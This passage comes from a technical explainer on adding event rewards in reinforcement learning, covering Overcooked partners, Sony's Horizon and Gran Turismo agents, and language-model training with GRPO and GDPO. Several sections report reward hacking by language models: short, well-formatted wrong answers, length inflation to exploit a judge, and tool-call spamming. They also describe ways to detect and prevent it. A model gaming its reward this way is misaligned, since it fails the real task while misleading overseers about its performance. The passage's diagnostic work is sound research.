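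The exception was Forced Coordination, a kitchen in which the chef on the left passes supplies across a counter and the chef on the right does all the cooking, plating and delivering. Only the right-hand chef performs the three weighted events, so changing the weights doesn't directly change the left-hand chef's behaviour. In the experiment the policy played on the right, and the random weights had done little to vary the left-hand partners it trained with. McDonald and Gonzalez add that left-hand chefs may also have learned less because they sometimes trained with partners whose weights discouraged using the supplies. Adding a weighted event for passing an item across the counter might have helped.

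The second experiment gave 116 people three versions of the same policy. In one version, they could encourage or discourage two behaviours: putting onions in the pot and delivering dishes (which here included plating). Another version had fixed settings that the player could see, and a third had hidden settings. McDonald and Gonzalez never assigned settings that discouraged both, to avoid a partner with degenerate behaviour.

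After each round, players rated their partner on a 21-point scale. After adjusting for the score, they rated the controllable partner 1.55 points more effective and 1.39 points more enjoyable than the one with hidden settings. Control raised these two ratings slightly more than an extra dish did, which added about 1.25 points to each. Showing fixed settings made the partner seem more predictable, but not significantly more effective or enjoyable. Ratings dropped when a partner's behaviour did not seem to match its settings, and the effectiveness and enjoyment ratings dropped further if the player had chosen those settings.

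For the last round in each kitchen, players chose which version to play with, and most chose the controllable one. In three of the five kitchens, they tended to encourage one behaviour and discourage the other, even though other settings scored as well or better on average. Players earned a bonus for every dish, so a lower-scoring choice cost them money. McDonald and Gonzalez see this as some evidence that people value a predictable partner, since a chef with one clear job is easier to anticipate. Another possible explanation is that players did not know which setting scored best, since there were nine combinations and each player had only three rounds with the controls before choosing.

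In Forced Coordination, where the AI chef had to do all the cooking, the great majority encouraged everything.

### Eighteen fighting styles

Researchers at Sony applied the idea to commercial video games. Capobianco, van Seijen and colleagues (2026), in *Coachable Agents for Interactive Gameplay*, trained an agent for Horizon Forbidden West, an adventure game in which the heroine fights animal-like machines. The task reward gives points for damaging the enemy and takes them away for dying or leaving the area. The designers added 18 style components:

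- one for fighting with a spear, called melee;
- one for using traps;
- six for using particular weapons;
- seven for damaging an enemy while it is in a certain state, such as burning or stunned;
- three for removing particular kinds of parts from the enemy.

The range of each weight depends on the style. The largest weight per point of damage is 0.3 for the Skykiller, an explosive weapon that the agent favours anyway, and 30 for the Icestorm Boltblaster, which it hardly uses by default.

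Many of these styles conflict. For example, the agent can't do all its damage with one weapon and all of it with another. In 87% of training episodes, the program therefore gives one style a random weight and sets the rest to 0. In 10% of episodes it draws all 18 weights independently, and in 3% it sets them all to 0, which trains the default behaviour.

Practising one style at a time could be wasteful, because each battle would teach the agent about only one of the 18 styles. The program avoids this by relabelling recorded steps with the rewards they would have earned under other weights. For example, if the agent hits a burning machine with an arrow during an episode that rewards melee, the hit earns no style reward, but the program can calculate its reward under the fire style and train on that too. It does this with four newly drawn sets of weights for every recorded step it trains on.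 Relabelling is valid because the weights change only the reward, not what happens in the game, but it requires a learning algorithm that can learn from actions chosen under other weights.

Capobianco and colleagues trained five policies and ran 57,000 battles against 19 kinds of enemy, with the requested weight at about 95% of its maximum. For most styles, the style score is the share of damage the agent did in the requested way. This score was between 0.98 and 1.00 for the six weapons, but only 0.41 for the "shock" style, which requests damage to stunned enemies. For part-removal styles, the score is the fraction of the relevant parts the agent removed, and it ranged from 0.37 to 0.60.

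The part-removal terms also had side effects. The detector counted a part as removed whether it came off whole or was destroyed, so the agent learned to blow off several at once with the Skykiller. Against the weakest enemy, 57 of 1,140 battles ran out of time. Capobianco and colleagues think this happened because removing a part earned much more reward than defeating such a weak machine, so the agent followed it around waiting for a good shot.

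Users can change the style during a battle, although the weights stayed fixed within each training episode. When asked for a different weapon, the agent switched in an average of 3.5 steps, or 0.7 seconds. It could also combine a weapon with an element, although it had almost never practised this. The requested weapon did the most damage of any weapon in 15 of 16 combinations, and the requested element did the most of any element in 12.

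### Which parts of the training mattered

Capobianco and colleagues repeated the training, changing one component at a time, and tested the results against the two hardest enemies. Without relabelling, both the win rate and the style score fell considerably. Relabelling with one extra set of weights was better than no relabelling, but the win rate was still lower than with four sets.

Drawing all 18 weights independently also did much worse than activating one style at a time. However, the test favoured activating one style at a time because it included only single-style requests. If users often ask for several styles together, the designer should include those combinations in training.

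More surprisingly, the agent did better when it had practised each style at many different weights than when it had trained only at the exact weight used in the test. Training with a range of weights therefore seems worthwhile even if the user gets only an on–off switch.

### Tyres, fuel and drifting in Gran Turismo 7

For the racing game Gran Turismo 7, the team used five style components: overtaking, defending, saving tyres, saving fuel and aggressiveness. They are compatible enough that the program draws their values independently. The first four are weights on reward terms. Aggressiveness instead uses two distances, one along the track and one across it, and the agent receives a penalty when it gets closer to another car than these distances. With a smaller sideways distance, the agent won more often and had more collisions.

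Saving tyres or fuel let the agent drive up to 60% longer before it needed a pit stop. At the strongest settings, each lap took 2 to 3 seconds longer. Over 20 laps the agent loses 40 to 60 seconds, so saving helps only if the avoided stops would have taken longer than that. The agent also needed to observe the conditions that the choice to save depends on, so the designers added tyre temperature, grip and engine signals to its input.

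The tyre-saving style penalises wear. Capobianco and colleagues report that reversing the penalty's sign, so that the agent is rewarded for wearing out its tyres, led to drifting, which means deliberately sliding the car through corners. This makes sense, because sliding wears tyres quickly. But in their appendix, the drifting agent has four separate weights for how far the tyres slip, and it drives a different car on a different track, so it is unclear whether the reversed penalty alone produced the drifting in their demonstration. Either way, a negative weight can produce a recognisable new behaviour, not just less of the old one.

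### The price of a style

In Horizon, the default agent won almost every battle, while the agent fighting in the melee style won 83%. The melee win rate may be lower because melee is a poor way to fight, or because a network that has to learn 18 styles learns each of them less well. Capobianco and colleagues trained specialist agents on one style each to separate these two effects.

| Style | Style score, adjustable agent | Style score, specialist | Win rate, adjustable agent | Win rate, specialist |
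|---|---|---|---|---|
| Melee | 0.90 | 0.92 | 0.83 | 0.86 |
| Traps | 0.98 | 0.99 | 0.92 | 0.95 |
| Icestorm Boltblaster | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.88 | 0.91 |
| Shock | 0.41 | 0.56 | 0.99 | 0.71 |
| Removing canisters | 0.37 | 0.34 | 0.96 | 0.65 |

The melee specialist won only 86%, so most of the loss comes from fighting with a spear, and about three percentage points come from sharing a network. The difference between specialist and adjustable agent is also three points for traps and the Boltblaster. The canister specialist did worse than the adjustable agent on both measures, which suggests that practising other styles helped the adjustable agent. Capobianco and colleagues compare this to the benefit of auxiliary tasks and suggest that the other styles also improve exploration. The shock specialist followed its style more closely than the adjustable agent but lost far more battles, so the better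 agent depends on what the user wants.

A user can reduce the drop in win rate by asking for less of the style. When Capobianco and colleagues varied the melee weight across its range, the win rate fell from close to 100% to 40%. That 40% is far below the 83% in the main test, perhaps because the battles were harder. They recommend choosing a weight from a graph of win rate against style score. Ordinary users would also find such a graph useful, because they can't tell from a number on a slider how many battles the agent will lose.

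These trade-offs are easy to measure in a game because winning has an agreed definition and a lost battle does no harm. Capobianco and colleagues suggest that a cleaning robot could work quietly while a baby sleeps. If that robot failed, it might break a vase, which a success rate would count the same as a missed patch of floor. Damage and tyre wear are also known exactly in the games, whereas the robot would have to estimate its own noise from a microphone. The researchers warn that the controls are reliable only within the range of weights used in training. In their battles, they did not test requests made mid-task by people who don't know that range.

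### Varied partners from random weights

Random event weights can also produce a variety of partners for another agent to train with. The agent does not see its partner's weights, so it has to infer the partner's habits from its behaviour. Zero-shot coordination is the ability to cooperate with a partner one has never trained with.

Yu and colleagues trained many Overcooked partners on random event weights, each alongside a teammate that pursued the game's own reward. Different weights often led to the same behaviour, so they counted the events in each partner's games and kept the partners whose counts differed most. They added an equal number of partners trained on the game's reward and trained the final agent with the resulting pool of 36. Without this filtering, the pool grew to 54, but the final agent did worse in two of the three kitchens tested.

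The difference was largest in the kitchen with the faraway tomatoes. With a scripted partner that only put tomatoes in pots, Yu and colleagues' agent scored 277.9, while agents from three other methods scored between 15.6 and 23.3. The other agents had trained with partners that always cooked onions, the more efficient choice, so they tended to spoil tomato soups by adding onions. In games with human players, only Yu and colleagues' agent correctly added tomatoes to a pot that already contained some. It also scored about as well as the others when the human preferred onions (340.3, compared with 325.1 to 343.7). The study's 60 participants were divided among five kitchens, so each kitchen's results with human players come from a small group.

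Yu and colleagues also prove that any fixed strategy a human might follow is optimal under some hidden reward. But that reward may not be a weighted sum of the listed events, and the proof does not cover people who adapt to their partner during the game.

Random weights can also produce partners that nobody would want to work with. *ZSC-Eval* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2023), a toolkit for testing cooperative agents, keeps the game reward in each partner's total so that sabotaging the cooking lowers the partner's reward. It also limits the size of the weights and how many events can have one. To choose a varied test set, it compares the teammates that each partner needs, rather than the partners themselves. For example, a partner that fetches onions and another that fills pots may both need someone to plate and deliver the soup, so including both would add little beyond including one.

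Random weights, like fixed ones, should be scaled down for events that occur more often. *Theory of Mind Guided Strategy Adaptation for Zero-Shot Coordination* multiplies a normally distributed random number by 0.15 for placing an onion, which happens three times per soup, and by 0.5 for picking up a plate, which happens once. Delivering a soup earns 20, so these bonuses mostly affect which of several about equally good ways of cooking the agent chooses.

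Much larger weights produce partners with stronger preferences. Yang, Jeong and colleagues (2026), in *Partially Observable Zero-shot coordination by Predicting Intention of Partner*, used a cooking game about burritos in which each player sees only a small area around itself. They gave partners a reward of 20 for each encouraged behaviour, such as washing plates, and −30 for each discouraged one. They halved these amounts for taking ingredients. They divided nine behaviours into three groups of three. Each group has eight combinations of encouraged and discouraged behaviours, which gave 24 candidate partners for each kitchen. From these they selected 12 test partners, which their agent never met in training.

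With these partners, their agent scored 249.0 in an open kitchen, compared with 165.5 for the best of six other methods. In a Forced Coordination kitchen it scored 25.4 against 24.0, a difference well within the margin of error. Yang and colleagues then asked 66 people to play with their agent and two of the others. People also scored highest with it and ranked it first most often. This is some evidence that such artificial partners can help predict which agent people will work with best.

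## Adding event terms to language-model training

Developers train language models on the same kind of sum, a task reward plus smaller rewards for named events. A language model writes text in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. *Modularized Reinforcement Learning on LLMs* (Yang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) describes the standard setup, in which the state is the prompt plus everything the model has written so far, and an action is the next token. The language model is the policy. An episode ends when the model stops writing or reaches a length limit.

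The environment reward usually comes once, at the end, from a program that checks the outcome. For a maths problem, the program extracts the final answer and compares it with the known one. For a programming problem, it runs the code on test cases. The discount factor is normally 1, so a correct answer earns the same reward however long it is.

Designers most often add reward terms for a required format, the use of one language throughout, a length within some limit, a correct tool call and a tool error. A tool is a program that the model can use, such as a search engine or a code interpreter. Most of the detectors for these events run once, on the finished answer, so the model can't collect a format reward repeatedly, as the parcel robot did with its pickups. But a wrong answer can still earn the added rewards.

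### Format and language in DeepSeek-R1

*DeepSeek-R1* (DeepSeek-AI, 2025) describes two models. The earlier one, DeepSeek-R1-Zero, received equally weighted rewards for giving a correct answer and for putting its reasoning between two specified tags. The tags make it easy to separate the reasoning from the answer. During training, the model's accuracy on the 2024 AIME, a difficult mathematics competition, rose from 15.6% to 77.9%.

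The reasoning was hard to read, however, and sometimes switched between English and Chinese. For DeepSeek-R1 itself, the developers added a third reward:

$$R_{\text{language}} = \frac{\text{words in the target language}}{\text{all words in the reasoning}}$$

Under the language-consistency term, 400 words of reasoning with 40 in the wrong language earn 0.9. In an ablation, language consistency deteriorated without the term, while adding it left maths performance about the same and made coding slightly worse. DeepSeek kept the term because people find the result more readable, so it expresses a preference and isn't meant to guide the model towards correct answers.

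The loss of accuracy can be more visible in languages other than English. *Think Natively* (2025) describes a small model meant to reason in the language of the question. Without its language-consistency reward, the model was more accurate but answered every question in English. The term would look harmful on a benchmark that counts only correct answers, even though it gives users the language they asked for.

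### Scoring each answer against its group

DeepSeek used a learning algorithm called group relative policy optimization, or GRPO, and so did most of the projects below. The model writes a group of answers to the same prompt (16 in DeepSeek's case), and the program compares their total rewards:

$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \text{mean}(r)}{\text{std}(r)}$$

Here $r_i$ is the total reward of answer $i$, std is the standard deviation, which measures how spread out the rewards in the group are, and $A_i$ is called the advantage. Training makes the tokens of an answer more likely if its advantage is positive and less likely if it is negative. If all the answers earn the same reward, the advantages are zero and the model learns nothing from that prompt.

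Suppose the model writes four answers, each of which can earn 1 for being correct and 1 for using the required format. Their total rewards have a mean of 0.75 and a standard deviation of 0.5 (dividing by one less than the number of answers, as many programs do).

| Answer | Correct | Format | Sum | Advantage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A: right, badly formatted | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0.5 |
| B: wrong, well formatted | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0.5 |
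| C: wrong, well formatted | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0.5 |
| D: wrong, badly formatted | 0 | 0 | 0 | −1.5 |

Training reinforces the correct answer exactly as much as each of the two well-formatted wrong answers. The group as a whole therefore pushes the model harder towards tidy formatting than towards correctness.

A larger weight on correctness breaks this tie. With a weight of 2, answer A gets an advantage of 1.22, and B and C get 0. But on a harder question the model may get all four answers wrong, and then only the format rewards differ. In that case the size of the format weight makes no difference. If two of the four answers are well formatted, they get an advantage of 0.87 and the others get −0.87, whether the format weight is 1 or 0.01, because dividing by the standard deviation cancels the weight.

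### Normalising each reward separately

Liu, Dong and colleagues (2026), in *GDPO*, address the tie by applying the formula to each reward before adding:

$$A_i = w_1 \frac{r_{1,i} - \text{mean}(r_1)}{\text{std}(r_1)} + w_2 \frac{r_{2,i} - \text{mean}(r_2)}{\text{std}(r_2)}$$

A final step rescales these totals across all prompts in the batch, so that adding more rewards does not make the updates larger. If we skip that step and use equal weights, the four answers now score as follows.

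| Answer | Correctness part | Format part | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| A: right, badly formatted | 1.50 | −0.87 | 0.63 |
| B and C: wrong, well formatted | −0.50 | 0.87 | 0.37 |
| D: wrong, badly formatted | −0.50 | −0.87 | −1.37 |

The correct answer scores higher only because correctness is the rarer event in this group. If two answers had been correct and only one well formatted, the well-formatted wrong answer would have scored 0.63 and the correct ones 0.37. If every answer in a group is either correct or well formatted but never both, the two parts cancel exactly. GDPO preserves differences that the plain sum loses, but the designer still has to specify which reward matters more.

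Liu and colleagues tested GDPO on tool calling. The format reward was 0 or 1, and the correctness reward ranged from −3 to 3 depending on whether the model chose the right tool and gave it the right parameters. Averaged over five runs with a 1.5-billion-parameter model, accuracy was 32.8% with GDPO and 30.2% with GRPO, and correct formatting was 80.7% and 76.3%. With a model twice as large, GDPO's gains over GRPO were 1.7 percentage points in accuracy and 0.6 in formatting.

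They also tried the plain sum without dividing by the standard deviation, as some recent systems do. The model then never learned the format, and 0% of its outputs were well formed. This is probably because the correctness reward spans six points and the format reward only one, so without the division the format differences had little influence.

However, *What Broke & Why* (Verma, 2026), a book about training small models on one or a few graphics processors, lists GDPO among the ideas that failed.

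### Short, tidy and wrong

Yuan, Fan and colleagues (2026), in *Uncovering and Mitigating Aggregation-Induced Reward Hacking in Multi-Reward Reinforcement Learning*, trained Qwen3-4B, a small open model, on maths problems with equal rewards for a correct answer, the right format and a controlled length. Between steps 35 and 40, the average total reward rose from 1.445 to 1.973, while the share of correct answers fell from 25.8% to 9.0%. The model had started writing short, well-formatted, wrong answers, which still earned the format and length rewards.

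Yuan and colleagues call this aggregation-induced reward hacking because every detector was accurate and the problem came from adding the rewards together. The answers were correctly formatted and short, but the sum gives 2 points to an answer that fails the task and satisfies everything else.

A simple calculation shows why this can pay. Answers had a limit of 3,000 tokens, and a model that reasons at length may hit the limit before it closes the required tags. Suppose it then earns nothing. Let $q$ be the probability that it finishes in time and $c$ the probability that a finished answer is correct. A serious attempt earns $q(2 + c)$ on average and a quick wrong answer earns 2, so the attempt is worthwhile only when

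$$q > \frac{2}{2 + c}$$

With $c = 0.6$, the model earns more by giving up than by trying to finish on harder problems, where it finishes less than 77% of the time. The half-trained parcel robot had the same incentive to keep looping.

Once most answers are short, recovery is difficult because few groups contain a correct answer that would make the others look worse by comparison.

Setting the correctness weight to twice each of the others lowers the required $q$ to $1/(1 + c)$, or 63%. Yuan and colleagues tried this ratio, and it recovered less than half of the lost accuracy. Their own method recalculates the weights during training, raising the weight of any reward that is low, unstable or no longer improving. The table gives averages over three sets of maths problems.

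| Training | Accuracy | Correct format |
|---|---|---|
| None | 55.9% | 25.6% |
| GRPO, equal weights | 37.5% | 94.4% |
| GRPO, double weight on correctness | 45.9% | 97.2% |
| GDPO, equal weights | 52.5% | 86.2% |
| GDPO, adaptive weights | 57.2% | 66.4% |
| GRPO, adaptive weights | 60.7% | 70.2% |

GDPO prevented most of the damage but still left the model less accurate than before training. The choice of weights mattered more than the choice between the two algorithms.

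The same thing happened outside maths. When Llama 3.1, another open model, was trained with equally weighted rewards for correctness and citations on questions that need long explanations, its citation score rose from 38.9 to 71.7, but its correctness score fell from 21.7 to 14.8. With adaptive weights, both scores rose, to 77.0 for citations and 65.3 for correctness. Adaptive weights made little difference on open-ended chat, where the rewards for helpfulness, correctness and coherence mostly rise together.

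Equal weights do not always cause a collapse. DeepSeek-Math-7B-Base, which had not been trained to follow instructions, began with 8.5% accuracy and 19.9% correct formatting. Training with equal weights raised these to 15.9% and 97.8%. The model had little accuracy to lose, and it may have gained some simply by formatting its answers correctly.

### Rewarding brevity only when the answer is right

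Liu and colleagues ran a similar test with a length reward that gave 1 to answers of up to 4,000 tokens and 0 to longer ones. Over about the first 100 training steps, their models learned to stay within the limit and became less accurate.

Lowering the weight on a length reward has little effect until the weight is much smaller if the limit is easy to meet, because the model can still earn the reward with little effort. With DeepSeek-R1-7B, reducing the weight to 0.75 or 0.5 changed the share of answers to AIME problems that ran over the limit by at most 0.4 percentage points with GRPO and 1.3 with GDPO. The model clearly wrote more long answers only when the weight was reduced to 0.25.

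Changing the condition for receiving the length reward worked better than changing its weight. Liu and colleagues gave the length reward only to correct answers. A short correct answer then earns 2, a long correct one earns 1 and a wrong one earns nothing, so every correct answer scores higher than any wrong one.

| Length reward | Algorithm | Accuracy | Answers over 4,000 tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
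| No training | – | 55.4% | 85.6% |
| For every short answer | GRPO | 50.2% | 2.1% |
| For every short answer | GDPO | 53.1% | 0.2% |
| Only if also correct | GRPO | 53.3% | 29.2% |
| Only if also correct | GDPO | 57.7% | 12.3% |

With the condition in place, the model could still write long answers when a problem needed them. Lowering the weight from 1 to 0.25 now produced steadily more long answers, so the weight also became a usable control.

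After a search agent exploited a reward with several components, Verma used a similar remedy and made the reward conditional on correctness. If a format reward is conditional in this way, a model that never gets an answer right earns nothing, so it can't learn the format. A designer may have to reward format on its own at first if the answer checker needs the format to find the answer.

In a coding experiment, Liu and colleagues made the length reward conditional, but they gave a third reward whenever the model's program ran without an error. On one set of contest problems, adding this third term to GDPO reduced the share of programs with errors from 13.2% to 2.5%, but the share of tests passed also fell slightly, from 65.8% to 65.6%. In all four problem sets, errors became rarer and the pass rate fell, by up to 3.3 percentage points. With GRPO, the pass rate was higher with the extra term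 in three of the four sets. Running without an error is only a loose sign of success, because the program can still print the wrong answer.

### A length term that guards against a biased judge

Sometimes the length term corrects a fault in the main reward. In *How2Everything*, Chang, Lo and colleagues (2026) trained models to write step-by-step instructions for everyday goals, such as making glazed nuts or selling a share of a flat. No program can test whether such instructions work, so a language model judged whether they contained a failure serious enough to prevent success. The judge agreed with the majority of human annotators 80.5% of the time.

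The total reward had three parts: the verdict of the judge, a check that the steps were correctly numbered, and a length reward. The length reward compares the answer with a reference text from the web. If $r$ is the length of the answer divided by the length of the reference, the model earns 1 when $r$ is between 0.8 and 1.2, and otherwise

$$\exp\!\left(-5 \cdot \frac{|r - 1| - 0.2}{0.8}\right)$$

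When Chang and colleagues left out the length reward, two models' answers averaged 34% and 53% longer than the reference. Answers of those lengths would receive length rewards of 0.42 and 0.13, respectively.

| Model | Length reward | Benchmark score | Length relative to reference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | Yes | 43.5 | 1.01 |
| Qwen3-4B | No | 54.4 | 1.34 |
| Qwen3-8B | Yes | 48.6 | 1.00 |
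| Qwen3-8B | No | 67.0 | 1.53 |

Before training, the models scored 30.3 and 38.5. Chang and colleagues conclude that the longer answers were exploiting the judge, which tends to favour wordy text. The benchmark alone therefore makes the length reward look like a serious mistake. *RLAR* (2026) reports a similar tendency, with outputs 30% longer when GPT-5 judged them than when part of the reward came from fixed rules.

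In another of their measurements, on answers from seven other models, each extra percentage point of length went with about 1.5% higher odds of passing, for the same topic and number of steps. At that rate, an extra 33 points would multiply the odds by about 1.6, and an extra 53 points by about 2.2. The odds actually rose by factors of 1.5 and 2.1, so the higher scores are roughly what one would expect from the extra length.

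The extra words may still have been useful. Many of the failures the judge checks for are omissions, such as a missing cooking time, and a longer answer has room for such details. People would have to follow both versions, or at least read them, to settle this. The gains with the length reward are better supported, because two outside judges, GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, also scored both Qwen models 8 to 9 points higher after training.

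Chang and colleagues also checked whether training had merely taught the format. They applied the same recipe to versions of one model saved at different points in its initial training on web text. Reinforcement learning added 3.6 points to a version from a tenth of the way through and 20.3 points to the final one. If the gain had come mainly from learning the format, the early versions should have improved about as much as the later ones.

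### Tool calls and tool errors

A model that uses tools works in turns, writing text or a command, reading the output and continuing. Events can happen many times in an episode, so the problem of repeated collection returns. Verma reports that a search agent spammed tool calls when its reward had no terms for behaviour. Rewarding every call would presumably have made that worse, but penalising calls can make an agent avoid a useful tool, as when the Doom agent stopped firing under a large ammunition penalty.

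The size of the penalty also seems to matter with language models. In *Teaching Language Models to Reason with Tools* (2025), a reward term for code use with a penalty of 0.1 raised the model's best accuracy on AIME problems from 37.9% to 43.1%. With a penalty of 0.5, accuracy reached 41.4% and then fell sharply. But the larger penalty was tested on a different starting model, so the penalty's size may not fully explain the difference.

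Ruan, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Long-Horizon RL Needs Muon*, used small, capped penalties to train agents that repair software. (Muon is a method for computing the changes to a network at each training step.) A repair earned 1 if it passed all the required tests and 0 otherwise. Two penalties applied to individual turns:

- An invalid action or a tool error gave −0.5.
- A response longer than 2,048 tokens gave a penalty of up to −0.5.

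The program added the two terms and limited the sum to between −0.25 and 0.25. A tool error therefore always brought a penalty of 0.25, and a long response in the same turn did not increase it. The program added the result to the advantage of the tokens in that turn only, so the penalty for one clumsy command did not apply to the rest of the repair.

How much 0.25 matters depends on the task. Suppose the agent normally repairs a certain fault 30% of the time. A success then has an advantage of about 0.7, and a turn with an error still gets 0.45, so training encourages it anyway. If the agent normally succeeds 80% of the time, a success is worth only 0.2 and the turn with the error gets −0.05. The penalty thus does most of its work on tasks that the agent can already do, where it makes sense to ask for tidier work. (These figures leave out a later rescaling across all tokens.)

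Ruan and colleagues repeated the training without the length penalty, without the tool-error penalty and without both. They plotted the resulting success rates but drew no separate conclusion about either penalty. The full recipe did better than the baselines with both models they tried. But it also changed how the program calculated advantages and limited updates, so this comparison doesn't show that the penalties caused the improvement. The success rates were also measured on the training tasks rather than on new ones.

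Errors need to be defined carefully in this kind of work. If a failing test counts as an error, the agent loses reward for running the tests that would show it what is wrong.

### A reward for counting reasoning steps

The term that looks most suspicious rewards a model for the number of lines in its reasoning. In *Enhanced LLM Reasoning by Optimizing Reward Functions with Search-Driven Reinforcement Learning*, Ahmadi, Sharif and Banad (2026) found it by having a language model write 50 candidate reward functions. They used each one to train a 3-billion-parameter Llama model on GSM8K, a set of school maths problems.

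Every run also included three fixed rewards for tags and correct answers. Together, these gave 8 to a correct and well-formatted answer, typically 3.5 to a wrong but well-formatted one, and −6.5 to an answer with no tags, even if its maths was right. The best candidate term added 3 for three or more lines of reasoning, 2 for two and 1 for one, and subtracted 1 if the reasoning section was missing, regardless of the answer. Accuracy was 64.9% with this term, compared with 43.8% with the fixed rewards alone.

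A model could earn the full reward of 3 by breaking one sentence into three lines, so Ahmadi and colleagues audited its answers. The model wrote 6.13 lines on average, about twice as many as it needed. Correct answers had more lines than wrong ones (6.47 against 5.51) and a higher density of arithmetic (0.63 against 0.51). We would expect padding to be as common in wrong answers as in correct ones, so they concluded that the evidence did not support simple padding.

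The group formula may explain why padding never became common. Once every answer in a group has at least three lines, each earns the same 3 from this term, and subtracting the group mean cancels it, so the term has no effect on training. It could only have mattered while some answers had fewer than three lines or no reasoning section, so it probably worked largely as another format reward.

Some of the gain may have come from formatting rather than better maths, because the scoring program counted any answer outside the right tags as wrong. Ahmadi and colleagues rescored several models with a more flexible program that looked for a number anywhere in the text. The score of a model trained with three added rewards rose from 58.5% to 67.7%. The best model under strict scoring, trained with five added rewards, had led it by 7.5 percentage points but reached only 67.3% under flexible scoring,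 so its whole lead came from formatting.

Three of the other candidates had harsh penalties and no condition on correctness, and training collapsed. Their F1 scores, which fall when answers are wrong or unreadable, were between 0.06 and 0.17, compared with 0.61 for the fixed rewards alone. One of the three set a permitted range for the length of the reasoning.

### Signs that a term has become the target

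A format term is most useful when the answer checker cannot find an answer that is not in the required format. A length term is most useful when the judge favours long answers, or when users pay for or wait for every word. The model will pursue either term for its own sake when that reward is easier to earn than the reward for a correct answer. Total reward cannot be used to detect this, because it rises whether the model is giving more correct answers or only earning more from the added term.

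Averaging the separate scores does not help either. Yuan and colleagues report an overall score that gives equal weight to accuracy, format and length. The collapsed Qwen model scored 75.4 and the model trained with adaptive weights scored 66.8, although the collapsed model solved far fewer problems.

The share of answers that are wrong but satisfy every added term is a more informative measure. Yuan and colleagues call it the shortcut ratio and tracked it throughout training. It takes little computation, because the program already has each reward separately, and it would have made the collapse visible within a few steps. The designer should also compare the model's accuracy with its accuracy before training, which was enough to expose the problem in Yuan and colleagues' experiment.

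If accuracy falls, the next step is to check whether the maths or the formatting has failed. *RLAR* describes models that scored 0.00 on GSM8K after training with three different learned reward models. The instructions required a row of hash signs before each GSM8K answer and a box around the answers to another set of problems, but the trained models used the box for both. A scoring program that accepts either format would show how many of the GSM8K answers were correct.

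When the main reward comes from a judge, it helps to plot answer length alongside the score. *CoRe* (Wen, Yang and colleagues, 2026) tracked both for a TikTok system that rewrites search queries, as well as how often the model stopped on its own. These measures showed the rewriter growing wordier while the reward alone suggested continued improvement.

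## Fading, constraining or learning the added terms

When measures like these show that an agent is pursuing an added term, the designer can lower the weight by hand and train again. But the new weight stays fixed for the whole run, even though the safe value depends on the agent's current skill. Other methods adjust the reward during training. They shrink the weight to zero, let it rise and fall with the event rate, learn it from its effect on the environment return, or add new penalties as exploits appear.

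### Fading the term to zero

A fade multiplies the weight by a factor that falls from 1 to 0 over the course of training. Over a fade of $N$ updates, three common shapes give these factors at update $t$, and all three give 0 once $t$ passes $N$:

$$\text{linear: } 1 - \frac{t}{N} \qquad \text{cosine: } \cos^2\!\left(\frac{\pi t}{2N}\right) \qquad \text{step: } 1$$

*Guide, Then Let Go* (2026) compares these shapes, but uses them to fade a teacher model's influence rather than an event term. The factors for $N = 80$ are as follows.

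| Update | Linear | Cosine | Step |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 0.75 | 0.85 | 1 |
| 40 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 1 |
| 60 | 0.25 | 0.15 | 1 |
| 81 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Once the factor multiplying the bonus reaches zero, the agent trains on the environment reward alone, so the policy that maximizes its reward is again the best policy for the task, however large the bonus was at the start.

Suppose the parcel robot's pickup bonus starts at 2 and fades linearly over 100 updates. The best policy is to loop until update 23, when the bonus falls to 1.54. Carrying the parcel is then best until about update 64, and pushing it is best after that. For a half-trained robot that completes only one delivery in five, looping is best whenever the bonus is above 0.31, which is the case until about update 85.

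Fading out the added reward does not remove the habits the agent has already learned. If the robot has only learned to loop, every rollout after the fade earns 0. Delivering would earn 6.56, but the learning algorithm has no deliveries to reinforce. A robot that has learned to carry may also keep carrying, because it can discover that pushing is better only if it still sometimes tries pushing. And if a habit does not lower the environment reward, training on that reward does not discourage it.

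With GRPO, lowering an added term's weight doesn't reduce its effect in groups whose answers all earn the same task reward, because the normalisation cancels the weight. In these groups, the term has no effect only when its weight is exactly zero.

### Wrestlers that only learned to stand

Bansal, Pachocki and colleagues (2017), in *Emergent Complexity via Multi-Agent Competition*, used a linear fade for simulated humanoids and four-legged "ants" that competed in sumo wrestling, penalty shoot-outs and two running games. A win earned 1,000, but a humanoid that can't yet stand will hardly ever win. They therefore added an exploration reward $s_t$ for basic skills such as standing and moving forward:

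$$r_t = \alpha\, s_t + (1 - \alpha)\, R_t$$

Here $R_t$ is the reward for the result, which is given only on the last step. The factor $\alpha$ fell from 1 to 0 over 500 training iterations, or 1,000 for the shoot-out. This was typically 10–15% of training.

For comparison, Bansal and colleagues trained agents that received both the full exploration reward and the reward for winning throughout training. Over 800 games at each of several points in training, the agents with the fade beat them by a clear margin. Without the fade, the sumo wrestlers learned only to stand and move towards the centre of the ring. The goalkeeper learned to stay upright but not to defend, and the kicker carried the ball to the goal instead of kicking it.

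The size of the standing bonus helps explain this. A humanoid received 5 for every step it stayed on its feet, with a discount factor of 0.995. Standing forever was therefore worth $5 / 0.005 = 1{,}000$, the same as an immediate win, before small deductions for effort and distance from the centre.

### When to end the fade

Researchers usually choose the end point of a fade by trial and error, according to *Multi-Agent Training for Pommerman* (2024). That project trained agents for a bomb-laying game and based the fade on the agent's performance instead of a fixed point in training. *Guide, Then Let Go* likewise describes a schedule that compares the student's success rate with the teacher's. The schedule withdrew the teacher after 52 updates on one task and 29 on each of two others, so no single end point would have suited all three.

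A designer can also fade the added terms in stages. *Emergent collective intelligence from massive-agent cooperation and competition* (2023) describes agents for Lux, a strategy game in which the player with more city tiles wins. The agents first earned rewards for basic skills. They then received a single reward at the end of each game, whose size was the square root of the difference in city tiles. It was positive for the winner and negative for the loser, so winning by 25 tiles earned 5 and winning by one tile earned 1. In the last stage, every win earned 1 and every loss earned −1.

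The schedule for changing an added term can affect the final model, even when the starting and final values are the same. *Train Long, Think Short* (2025) trained language models under a limit on answer length that shrank to about a third of its starting value. It compared schedules that had the same first and last limits but lowered the limit at different times. Final accuracy differed substantially. The slow schedule reached only 9.8% on a set of harder maths problems, though a score that low may point to a failed run.

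### Fading rewards for tool use

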